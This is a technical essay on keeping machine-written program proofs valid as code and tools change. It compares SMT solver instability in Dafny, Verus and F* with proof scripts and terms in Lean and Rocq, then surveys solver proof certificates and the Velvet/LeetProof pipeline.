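A recent experiment suggests that faster checking can lead to better results. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean port of CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active time with the Lean port and 24 with the Rocq original to make the compiled programs run faster without breaking the correctness proof. In Lean, the model completed full builds of 106 candidate versions, or one every 14 minutes on average. In Rocq, it completed 40, or one every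 36 minutes, with broadly similar token use. Compared with the original compiler, the best Lean version cut the running time of 29 test programs by 11.7%, while the best Rocq version cut it by 2.3%. Part of this gap comes from differences between the Lean port and the original that existed before the model began. Wang and colleagues ran only one trial with each, and they caution that, besides build speed, the result could reflect the model's skill in each language, the available proof automation and the model's choice of what to try.

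## Keeping proofs valid when code and tools change

When GPT-6 Astra optimised the two versions of CompCert, each change it tried could break a proof that used to pass. Changes to the code, the specification, a library or the verifier can likewise break the proofs of any verified program that stays in use, and someone then has to pay for new ones. The U term in the cost formula is the cost of these new proofs.

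| Change | SMT-backed verifier | Proof assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Code or specification changes meaning | New conditions, and often new annotations | New proofs for the affected theorems |
| Renaming or reordering only | The solver may fail on conditions it used to prove | Scripts need the new names |
| Library update | Different background facts in many queries | Scripts fail if they use lemmas or definitions that changed |
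| Tool upgrade | The solver searches differently | Tactics may behave differently |

A proof that stops passing after a harmless change doesn't mean the program is wrong. Such failures take time and money to fix, but they don't raise q, the chance of a false verdict.

### Why a harmless edit can break a solver-backed proof

Many facts in a verification condition hold for every value, and Z3 uses heuristics to choose which values to apply them to. It can run out of time if it tries too many, as in the Dafny proofs about networks, or fail to find the proof if it tries too few.

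*A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose that f(x+1) > f(x) for every x, that f(0) > 0 and that f(3) < 0. These facts contradict each other, and the solver can show this by applying the first fact to 0, 1 and 2. It finds those values by matching patterns. The term f(0) matches the pattern f(x), so the solver applies the fact to 0. This produces f(1), which also matches.

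Without a limit, this process could go on forever. Z3 therefore gives each term a depth, roughly the number of steps it took to produce, and skips any step that would exceed a set maximum. In the example, the maximum is 3. The solver reaches f(2) at depth 2, and one more step produces the contradiction.

A second general fact could lead from f(0) to f(2) in one step that the verifier has set to count as three. If Z3 used this fact first, it could record f(2) at depth 3. The last step would then exceed the maximum, and Z3 would stop and return "unknown". Which fact Z3 uses first can depend on the order of the formulas in the query, so moving a definition in the source file can make a valid proof fail. This sensitivity to changes that don't affect meaning is called *instability*.

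Real queries are much larger. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows a short Verus function that finds an upper bound for a list of integers. The query for one of its conditions is about 6,000 lines long, because Verus adds a large set of standard axioms.

### How common instability is

In *Mariposa* (2023), Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues measured instability in 17,043 queries from six finished projects. They varied each query without changing its meaning by shuffling its assertions, renaming its symbols or changing the solver's random seed. They made 60 variants of each kind and gave Z3 60 seconds to prove each one. Broadly, they called a query unstable if Z3 proved more than 5% but less than 95% of its variants. The table shows the results for Z3 4.12.1, the newest version at the time, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

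| Project | Tool | Queries | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo, a security hypervisor | Dafny | 2,054 | 5.0% |
| VeriBetrKV, a key-value store | Dafny | 5,325 | 2.9% |
| VeriBetrKV with linear types | Modified Dafny | 5,600 | 3.1% |
| DICE*, a measured boot protocol | F* | 1,536 | 0.8% |
| Part of Komodo | Serval | 773 | 0.5% |
| vWasm, a WebAssembly compiler | F* | 1,755 | 0.2% |

The overall share of unstable queries was 2.6%. It was probably higher during development, because the teams had usually fixed the worst cases before they published their code. Verus seems more stable. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports that the same test found no unstable queries among 363 in one Verus project and 5 among 1,472 in another.

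Even a small share of unstable queries can cause frequent build failures. Suppose a project has 1,000 queries and 26 of them are unstable. If a change reshuffles every query and each unstable one has a 90% chance of passing, the build has a 6% chance of passing.

Zhou and colleagues raised Z3's time limit from 60 to 150 seconds for two of the Dafny projects. Z3 then solved some queries that had previously been too hard, but the share of unstable queries hardly changed.

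Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) report in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* that harder queries also tend to be less stable. With Z3, 8% of randomly chosen model-checking queries were unstable, compared with 29% of a set chosen for difficulty. None of their queries came from Dafny, Verus or F*, so the percentages may not apply to those tools.

### Whether solver-backed proofs are reproducible

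In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura concludes that a reliable AI pipeline can't depend on solver-backed proofs because they are "not reproducible". He bases this on his objections about solver updates and equivalent rewrites of specifications.

The evidence supports his warning about solver updates, at least for Dafny. All three Dafny projects in the Mariposa study became less stable with newer versions of Z3. Across the six projects, 285 queries that were stable with a 2019 version of Z3 were unstable with a 2020 version. Zhou and colleagues traced 192 of them to two small code changes that affected how Z3 orders the parts of an "or" formula. Z3's developers later fixed the problem. But these 285 queries are only 1.7% of the total, and the F* and Serval projects showed no similar decline.

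De Moura's point about equivalent specifications is harder to test. The Mariposa variants keep each formula's structure, but rewriting a specification may change it, so the rate for rewritten specifications could be higher than 2.6%.

If the query, Z3 version, seed and settings stay the same, Z3 should repeat the same search, so "not reproducible" is too strong a description of a pipeline that fixes its tools. A slower machine can still hit a time limit, so verifiers can also limit the solver by a count of its work, although Zhou and colleagues note that the count omits some of that work. A buyer can therefore reproduce an earlier result with the same tools, but can't assume that every proof will still pass after an upgrade.

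Pinning the solver version also keeps any soundness bugs that its developers have since fixed, so delaying an upgrade reduces maintenance but may raise q. In 2023, F* still used a version of Z3 that was about four years old, and Dafny had stopped using that version only that year.

Switching solvers would break far more proofs. Shah and colleagues ran cvc5 on queries from projects already verified with Z3. cvc5 solved 95.3% of a set of Verus queries within a minute, but only 54.9% of the F* queries.

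### Making solver-backed proofs more stable

The most useful remedy is to give the solver fewer facts. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues report that irrelevant facts account for 78% of the instability in existing verification queries. Before the solver starts, their tool, SHAKE, filters out facts that seem unrelated to the goal.

Authors can also hide definitions in the source code, as Claude did for the Lengauer–Tarjan proof in Dafny. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* lists 11 documented uses of this technique, all of which ended with a verified method. The vWasm team got its very low rate similarly, by limiting background lemmas and choosing by hand the patterns that trigger each general fact. It also turned off Z3's solver for products of variables. This took a lot of manual work, which models might now do more cheaply.

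Solver developers can remove some causes of instability themselves. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (2025), Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues traced six of 11 unstable queries to bugs in Z3, two to poor settings and three to mistaken expectations about how Z3 uses patterns. They argue that most instability is fixable, but they didn't choose the queries systematically. Each query took several person-days to diagnose, after months of training.

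Some of the same researchers later corrected how Z3 calculates depth, and Z3 has included the correction since version 5.0. They tested it on 5,500 variants of 55 queries, nearly all of the Mariposa study's most persistently unstable ones. "Unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29, but timeouts only fell from 1,813 to 1,779, so total failures fell by about 21%.

A pipeline can also test each proof's stability before accepting it. This matters more when a model writes the annotations, because a model that keeps editing until Dafny accepts the proof may stop at a version that passed by luck. The Mariposa figures come from projects that people had written and cleaned up, so machine-written proofs could be less stable. A proof that passes only half of its shuffled variants has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten in a row. The test should shuffle and rename as well as change the seed, because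 37% of the unstable queries in the Dafny version of Komodo showed up only under shuffling and 4% only under reseeding.

### Why proof scripts break and proof terms do not

Upgrading a proof assistant can affect a proof script and its stored proof term differently. The term already contains every step, so checking it with the same kernel and library always gives the same result. A newer kernel should also accept the term unless the developers have changed the logic or fixed a bug that the proof relied on.

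A proof script depends on names, definitions and the behaviour of tactics. The earlier Lean proof about `sumTo` uses the lemma `Nat.mul_add`. If a library update renamed that lemma, the script would fail even though the theorem was still true. The script would also fail if someone redefined `sumTo` as the sum of a list, because the expression it rewrites would no longer appear.

A script can also survive a change that invalidates the stored term. Suppose someone swaps the two parts of the definition of `sumTo (n + 1)`, making it `(n + 1) + sumTo n`. The kernel rejects the old term because it refers to the original order. The script still works because the same commands produce a new term and `ring` doesn't depend on the order of addition. This is why developers keep scripts as well as terms.

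Moving to a new version of Lean normally means running all the proof scripts again. The soundness fixes of August and September 2026 show why a buyer may have to do this often. A team that isn't ready to repair its scripts can export its existing proof terms and check them with a current independent kernel.

Lean scripts that use `grind` may have some of the instability that de Moura attributes to solvers, because `grind` also relies on heuristics. Unlike those solvers, though, `grind` leaves a proof term when it succeeds. The Mariposa percentages can't show how often Lean scripts break, because shuffling a solver's input has no direct equivalent in Lean. Accounts of proof assistants usually describe upkeep as a major burden but don't give hours per upgrade, so a buyer can't yet use published figures to compare U for the two routes.

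### Whether machine-written proofs can be disposable

Langley argues on ImperialViolet that models could make much of this upkeep unnecessary. He starts from *proof irrelevance*, the idea that once a theorem's statement is right, it only matters that a proof exists. Code and other proofs that use the theorem depend only on its statement. If a change breaks the proof, any other valid proof will do, so a team with a model that writes proofs cheaply could generate a new one instead of repairing the old one.

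This would remove much of the need for what the seL4 team called "proof engineering", which means structuring proofs so they are easier to update after a change. Langley allows two exceptions to proof irrelevance. Proof engineering still matters as long as repairs are expensive, and a complicated proof can take too much memory to check. He also warns that when types carry detailed guarantees, changing one may require updating every type built on it.

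Langley's argument works best for one theorem with a fixed statement. A large proof also contains many intermediate lemmas, and other proofs depend on their statements. The 37 Dafny algorithms have about 64 lemmas each. A model can replace the proof of any one lemma without affecting the others, but if a code change makes a lemma false, the model has to find a new statement and fix every proof that used the old one.

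Proof irrelevance is also less useful with an SMT-backed verifier. Two sets of annotations may prove the same postcondition, but one may pass under every shuffle and the other under only half of them. The stable set is better because it will probably need fewer repairs. In Lean, two proofs of a theorem can also differ in checking time and in how easily their scripts break, but once the kernel has accepted a proof term, shuffling can't change the result.

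### How well models repair proofs

The CompCert experiment is the strongest evidence that a model can keep a large proof up to date in a proof assistant, because GPT-6 Astra completed full builds of dozens of modified compilers in both Lean and Rocq. Claude's repairs in Sergey's borrow-checker project are further evidence of this.

Proof repair can fail when a change of representation affects many lemma statements at once, because regenerating individual proofs isn't enough. Claude tried such a change in the unfinished Fiducia proof.

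The evidence from solver-backed verification includes the old SPARK proof that Ochem's agent repaired in about an hour and the proofs that the *Proofs Promptly* agents moved to new frameworks.

An agent repairing a Dafny proof first has to work out why it failed. According to *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, the statement may be false, an invariant may be too weak, a fact may be missing, or the solver may have too much to process. The Eindhoven workflow has about 25 techniques for these problems. The researchers used them on new proofs, but an agent could also use them to repair proofs after an upgrade. It could also run the tool that Zhou, Shah and colleagues present in *Cazamariposas*, which diagnoses and repairs individual failures caused by instability.

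These projects changed different things, so their results don't establish which route makes proofs easier to repair. A buyer could test this by verifying an early version of a component with both tools, then having an agent update the proofs through the component's next 50 recorded changes. The test should include at least one upgrade of each tool and record both human hours and model charges.

### When nobody can read the old proof

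Regenerating proofs for small programs is so cheap that the occasional failure matters more than the usual cost. At the VeriContest average of $1.78 per problem, regenerating 1,000 Lean proofs would cost $1,780. If an engineer had to spend a day fixing just one of them, that would cost about $1,700 at Milnes's rate of $375,000 a year, or about as much as regenerating all 1,000.

An unreadable proof can take much longer to repair. If a later change broke part of Spiwack's long Rocq proof and the model couldn't replace it, an engineer might have to work out the whole argument again, including the invariant. Long solver-backed proofs have the same problem, and the largest in the Eindhoven collection also runs to thousands of lines.

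The old proof can also help engineers diagnose failures, a use that proof irrelevance leaves out. When regeneration fails, the team doesn't know whether the model missed a proof or the new code is wrong. An engineer who can follow the old proof can look for the step that no longer holds, which may point to the bug. Without the old proof, they have to search for a counterexample or reconstruct the reasoning.

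A team can keep that information without making every line readable. The Eindhoven workflow stores its proof designs, lessons from earlier proofs and a list of failed approaches, with instructions for Claude to consult them before starting a new proof. A buyer could require a short explanation of each main invariant and lemma, and let the model rewrite the steps between them as often as needed.

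## Using solvers to find proofs and a kernel to check them

An SMT-backed verifier relies on its solver both to find a proof and to check it. A pipeline can separate these jobs by having the solver record its reasoning and a small, simple kernel check the record. The solver still has to be large and complex to find proofs, but a bug in it then leads to a failed proof instead of a false verdict.

### What a proof certificate contains

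A *proof certificate* is a record of the inferences that led a solver to its answer. Suppose a program needs x ≤ z at a point where x ≤ y and y ≤ z already hold. The verifier negates the conclusion and sends the solver three formulas: x ≤ y, y ≤ z and z < x. To prove the condition, the solver has to show that they can't all be true. The answer reaches the kernel in three steps:

1. The solver finds a contradiction and logs how it got there. Adding the three inequalities gives x + y + z < y + z + x. Both sides are the same sum, so subtracting it leaves 0 < 0. The certificate is the list of multipliers (1, 1, 1), which records how many times to count each inequality.
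2. A translator turns the log into proof steps. In Lean, it can add two inequalities with the theorem that a ≤ b and c < d imply a + c < b + d.
3. The kernel checks each step, including the last one, that no number is less than itself.

If the formulas were x ≤ 2y, y ≤ z and 2z < x, the multipliers would be (1, 2, 1). A wrong list does no harm, because the translator can't use it to build a proof that the kernel would accept. With (1, 1, 0), for instance, the first example gives only x ≤ z, which is not a contradiction.

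Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The solver may have to pick three useful inequalities out of thousands, while the checker only adds up the ones it receives. Other kinds of reasoning need other entries in the log. For example, 0 < x and x < 1 contradict each other if x is an integer, but no multipliers can show this, because both inequalities hold when x is a half. The solver must first log a rounding step that turns x < 1 into x ≤ 0.

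A solver that handles many types of data needs many such rules. *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates*, an article by developers of the solver cvc5, counts 72 kinds of inference about text strings alone. To limit the slowdown, cvc5 keeps only a sketch of the proof during the search and fills in the details once it has an answer, so it wastes little work on dead ends. Amazon uses cvc5's certificates as evidence in audits of its payment-card security.

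### Four ways to turn a solver's answer into a checked proof

*Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) describes the authors' tool lean-smt, which replays proofs from the SMT solver cvc5 in Lean. The tool first simplifies the Lean goal and translates it into SMT-LIB, the standard input format for SMT solvers. It then matches each step of cvc5's proof to a Lean theorem, a tactic or a small verified program. Lean's kernel checks the result against the original Lean goal, so users don't have to trust cvc5 or the translation. For example, every type in SMT-LIB has at least one value, but a Lean type can be empty, and the replay fails if a proof depends on that difference.

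SMTCoq's developers wrote a certificate checker in Rocq and proved it correct, so Rocq can run the checker instead of replaying each step. This is fast, but if the certificate format changes, the developers have to prove the checker correct again. SMTCoq can read proofs only from versions of the solver veriT up to 2016 and from CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5.

Isabelle's Sledgehammer can replay a solver's steps. It can also keep only the list of facts the solver used and have a prover inside Isabelle find a new proof from them. *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (Clune, Barbosa and Avigad, 2026) presents a compromise for Lean called QuerySMT, which keeps the facts used and some intermediate results, called hints. `grind` proves each hint, and a second prover, Duper, combines them.

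In one example, the goal is to prove that only one input gives the smallest value of a function on the integers, given that the function has a smallest value and never takes the same value twice. Neither `grind` nor Duper could prove this alone, but together they succeeded with three of cvc5's eight hints. The finished Lean script no longer calls cvc5, so an update to cvc5 can't break it.

### How often the translation succeeds

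Mohamed and colleagues tested lean-smt on 5,000 problems that Sledgehammer had generated from Isabelle proofs and on 24,817 problems from a solver competition. They included Ethos, a standalone checker written in C++, for comparison. SMTCoq handles only the 11,804 competition problems without statements about "every" or "some" value.

| Problems | Solver and checker | Proofs from the solver | Checked without gaps |
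|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle | cvc5, lean-smt | 2,868 | 2,847 (99%) |
| Isabelle | veriT, Sledgehammer | 2,211 | 2,180 (99%) |
| Competition | cvc5, lean-smt | 21,595 | 14,099 (65%) |
| Competition | cvc5, Ethos | 21,541 | 18,018 (84%) |
| Competition | veriT, SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 (100%) |

Mohamed and colleagues give lean-smt's competition result as 71%, but that figure includes proofs in which cvc5 left some steps unjustified. SMTCoq's score is perfect, but veriT supplied proofs for only about a third of the problems it could have handled. Lean-smt fully checked 4,869 of those 11,804 problems.

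For 98% of the Isabelle problems, lean-smt replayed the proof in less than a second, and the rest took under five seconds. On most competition problems, lean-smt took at most about ten times as long as Ethos. For one kind of arithmetic, running compiled code was up to 25 times faster than calculating in the kernel, but it adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base.

The biggest gap is that lean-smt covers about 200 of cvc5's 662 proof rules and doesn't yet handle strings, floating-point numbers or *bit-vectors*, the fixed-width integers that processors use. A buyer verifying cryptographic code would need Lean's separate `bv_decide` tactic for bit-vectors.

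Clune and colleagues measured how much is lost on ordinary Lean theorems. They gave each tool 30 seconds and the lemmas used in the existing proof. The first row counts every theorem that cvc5 reported as proved, without checking its answer.

| | Integers (2,058 theorems) | Natural numbers (3,270) | Lists (4,576) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5, unchecked | 55% | 45% | 19% |
| QuerySMT | 41% | 27% | 16% |
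| `grind` | 26% | 25% | 10% |
| lean-smt | 16% | 1% | 10% |

QuerySMT therefore kept about three-quarters of cvc5's results on integers and 60% on natural numbers. These figures slightly overstate its success because they count a proof as found even if `grind` could not prove every hint, which happened for about 5% of all the theorems tested. Lean-smt scored 1% because it lacked support for natural numbers, but its developers can add that support. The test used Lean 4.22, the first version to include `grind`, so newer versions may do better.

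### When the types do not match

Even a complete translator can give the solver a problem in a form that takes too long to solve. Galois' *Automated Lean Proofs for Every Type* describes an intern's work on Jolt, a system that produces short proofs that a program ran correctly. Jolt stores bits as elements of a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. A solver for finite fields timed out on nine of ten sampled tables of operations. The team built a tactic that first proves the values are bits and then passes the problem to `bv_decide`, which solved all ten in under three minutes.

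The intern estimates that the tactic saved 320 hours across 32 tables, because proving one simple operation by hand had taken ten hours. Building the tactic took most of a summer, so it is worth doing mainly when a team has many similar proofs.

Certificates could also make it safe to use a solver that nobody has reviewed. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write an SMT solver for formulas about equality. It solved 7,468 benchmark problems, almost as many as Z3's 7,500. But when the solver exported Lean proofs of its "unsatisfiable" answers, Lean confirmed only 285. Lean's `grind` tactic failed on 2,244, and most of the others ran out of time. The exported proofs left too much for Lean to work out, and the model had trouble identifying which steps the solver needed to record. No wrong proof turned up, but a solver with this success rate would leave most of a project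 unproved.

### What a certificate for a whole program would need

A certificate for one solver query proves one formula. It doesn't prove that the formula says the right thing about the program. For the summing loop in Dafny, a complete proof would need three parts:

- a proof that the Boogie version of the method behaves like the Dafny original, which requires a formal semantics for Dafny;
- a proof that the entry, one-pass and exit conditions together imply that the Boogie version is correct;
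- a checked certificate for each of the three conditions.

The first part also has to justify the background axioms that the verifier adds to each query. If those axioms contradicted each other, the solver could prove anything, and the certificate would still be valid.

Researchers have built several of these parts. In *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator* (2021), a modified version of Boogie writes an Isabelle proof for the second part each time it runs. It succeeded on 96 of 100 test programs. The proofs were 41 to 89 times as long as the code, and Isabelle usually checked them in under a second per line of code. But as *Certifying C program correctness with respect to CompCert with VeriFast* (2021) points out, these proofs don't prove the conditions, so they aren't full correctness proofs. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (2024) deals with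 the first part, the translation into an intermediate language.

*Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) comes closest to a complete chain. It defines the meaning of a subset of Dafny with loops, arrays and recursive methods, then proves a verification condition generator and a compiler correct for that subset. A second verified compiler, CakeML, turns the first compiler's output into machine code. If the same proof assistant also checked a proof of every verification condition, users would no longer have to trust Boogie, Z3 or Dafny's own compiler.

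None of these projects covers the whole of Dafny, and none covers Verus or F\*. Verus and F\* would need their own proofs of the encoding, and they currently depend on Z3, while lean-smt reads proofs only from cvc5. Switching to cvc5 would be easier for Verus than for F\*, since cvc5 fails on far more of the F\* queries. Full certificates could be worth the effort for heavily used code such as Amazon's authorization engine, which is verified in Dafny and, according to Bakšys and colleagues, runs a billion times per second. For most buyers, though, whole-program certificates are still at the research stage.

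### Building the solver into the proof assistant

The other design avoids certificates by building the automation into the proof assistant, where the automation constructs a proof as it works. Lean's `grind` is the main example. In a June 2026 talk, the Lean team compared it to a whiteboard on which several cooperating engines write facts.

Suppose a = b, f(a) ≤ y and y < f(b). Because a = b, one engine records that f(a) = f(b). The arithmetic engine can then replace f(b) with f(a) to get the contradiction f(a) ≤ y < f(a). Other engines apply general lemmas to particular values, split a goal into cases and solve polynomial equations. Each engine produces a justification for its conclusions that becomes part of the proof term.

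`grind` works directly on Lean's types, so it avoids the translation into SMT-LIB and the risk that a proof can't be translated back into Lean. However, its search is weaker. In the test by Clune and colleagues, it proved about half as many integer theorems as cvc5 reported proving, so a model using `grind` would have to prove more goals by other means.

Velvet, the Dafny-style verifier built in Lean, applies this automation to methods written much like Dafny's, with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. Lean turns each method into an ordinary Lean function. A library called Loom generates the verification conditions, and a Lean theorem guarantees that they imply the program's correctness. Each condition is an ordinary Lean goal, so a user can try `grind` or an SMT solver first and, if that fails, prove the goal by hand or give it to a model. In Dafny, a model that gets stuck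 can only keep changing the annotations until Z3 succeeds.

Some of the tools available to Velvet can weaken its guarantee. Velvet uses lean-auto to send goals to a solver, and the version of lean-auto behind Clune and colleagues' first row accepts cvc5's answer without a proof. Lean records such a result as a `sorry`, which the usual check of the axiom list would reveal.

### LeetProof, a pipeline built on Velvet

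Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, used Velvet to build LeetProof, which starts from a problem in plain English and produces a specification, a program and a proof. "Multi-modal" means that one tool offers random testing, automatic proof and step-by-step proof. LeetProof uses the cheapest method that works at each stage:

1. A model writes a specification and about ten test cases. Random testing checks that the specification accepts each expected answer and rejects others.
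2. The model writes the program and its loop invariants. Tests run the program on random inputs and check every invariant before the loop and after each pass.
3. Automatic tactics prove as many conditions as they can. The model proves the rest, splitting hard ones into lemmas.

One task was to decide whether a list is a rotated sorted list, such as 4, 1, 2, 3. A draft specification required only that if the program returns true, the list has this property, so a program that always returns false would satisfy it. The test caught the mistake because the specification accepted both true and false as outputs for the list 1, 2, 3.

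On their own, the same tests found 18 faulty specifications among the 161 in CLEVER, a published benchmark. Together with an AI prover called Aristotle, they found 16 among the 189 in Verina, another benchmark. Testing found 13 of the Verina faults in nine minutes, while using Aristotle to compare specifications took about eight hours. But testing missed errors in three of the 188 specifications that LeetProof wrote for Verina problems, because none of its test cases reached the edge cases where those specifications were wrong.

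Feng and colleagues tested the full pipeline on 50 programming problems, giving GPT-5.2 a budget of $5 for each. They compared LeetProof with a simpler method in which the model wrote a Lean function and its proof directly. Both methods received the same specifications and used the same proof agent. Aristotle then attempted the unfinished proofs.

| Outcome | LeetProof | Lean directly |
|---|---|---|
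| Proved within $5 | 28 | 17 |
| Proved later by Aristotle | 18 | 23 |
| Program written but never proved | 0 | 7 |
| No acceptable program | 4 | 3 |

Only LeetProof finished 15 of the problems within the budget, and only the direct method finished another 4, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. With Claude Opus 4.6 on half the problems, the difference was only 10 to 7, which could easily be chance. One problem that favoured the direct method was reversing only the letters in a text. A recursive function skips the other characters naturally, while the loop version needs a complicated invariant.

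The results support splitting the work into stages, but they don't isolate the effect of solver-like automation, because the stages and tests changed too. Feng and colleagues, some of whom developed Velvet, used 15 of the 50 problems to shape the pipeline. They acknowledge that better models could narrow the gap. The gap may already have narrowed, since Claude Opus 5.5 later proved every VeriContest theorem in Lean, although it was given the finished code. The study did not include Dafny.

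### Three pipelines for the same task

Another of Feng and colleagues' examples lets us compare three pipelines. The task is to decide whether a number n is *not* prime by trying divisors from 2 upward, stopping when the square of the divisor exceeds n. Any proof needs the fact that a non-prime number above 1 has a divisor from 2 up to its square root. This is true because if n = d × e and both d and e were larger than the square root of n, their product would exceed n.

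Velvet generated 15 conditions for this program, and automation proved 14 of them, all except the fact about square roots. Only the Velvet column below comes from a run, while the others follow from how the tools work. "Basic tactics" means commands such as `induction` and `rw`, but not `grind`.

| | Model and Dafny | Model and basic Lean tactics | Model and Velvet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes | Program, invariants, probably a lemma about square roots | Program, the square-root proof and all routine steps | Program, invariants, a proof of the square-root fact |
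| The buyer trusts | Translation to Boogie, condition generator, Z3, Dafny's compiler | Lean's kernel and compiler | Lean's kernel and compiler, if every tactic returns a full proof |
| It tends to fail when | Z3 times out, or a later change makes the proof unstable | The proof gets long, or the model cites lemmas that don't exist | An invariant is too weak, or automation leaves too many conditions |

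All three also depend on the specification.

The model has to do nearly the same work for the Dafny and Velvet versions. Because the square-root fact involves products of variables, a Dafny proof would probably need it as a separate lemma. The version with basic tactics takes much more work, because the model must also write out the 14 routine arguments, such as why the loop counter never falls below 2. Solver-like automation in Lean can therefore remove much of the extra labour that made kernel-checked proofs expensive, without adding the solver to the trusted base.

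The amount of extra work depends on the program. For the rotated list, automation proved 14 of 18 conditions and left four to the model. Feng and colleagues report that automatic solvers handle a smaller share of conditions in Lean than in Dafny, so larger programs could leave the model many more to prove. Velvet is also new, and models' training data contains little of it. The prompt in *WybeCoder* (2026), another system that generates Velvet programs, has to include an explanation of the language's syntax, such as that its only loops are `while` loops.

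Velvet programs are Lean programs, so a team that must ship Rust can't use this pipeline as it stands. The team can still use `grind` on Rust code that Aeneas has translated.
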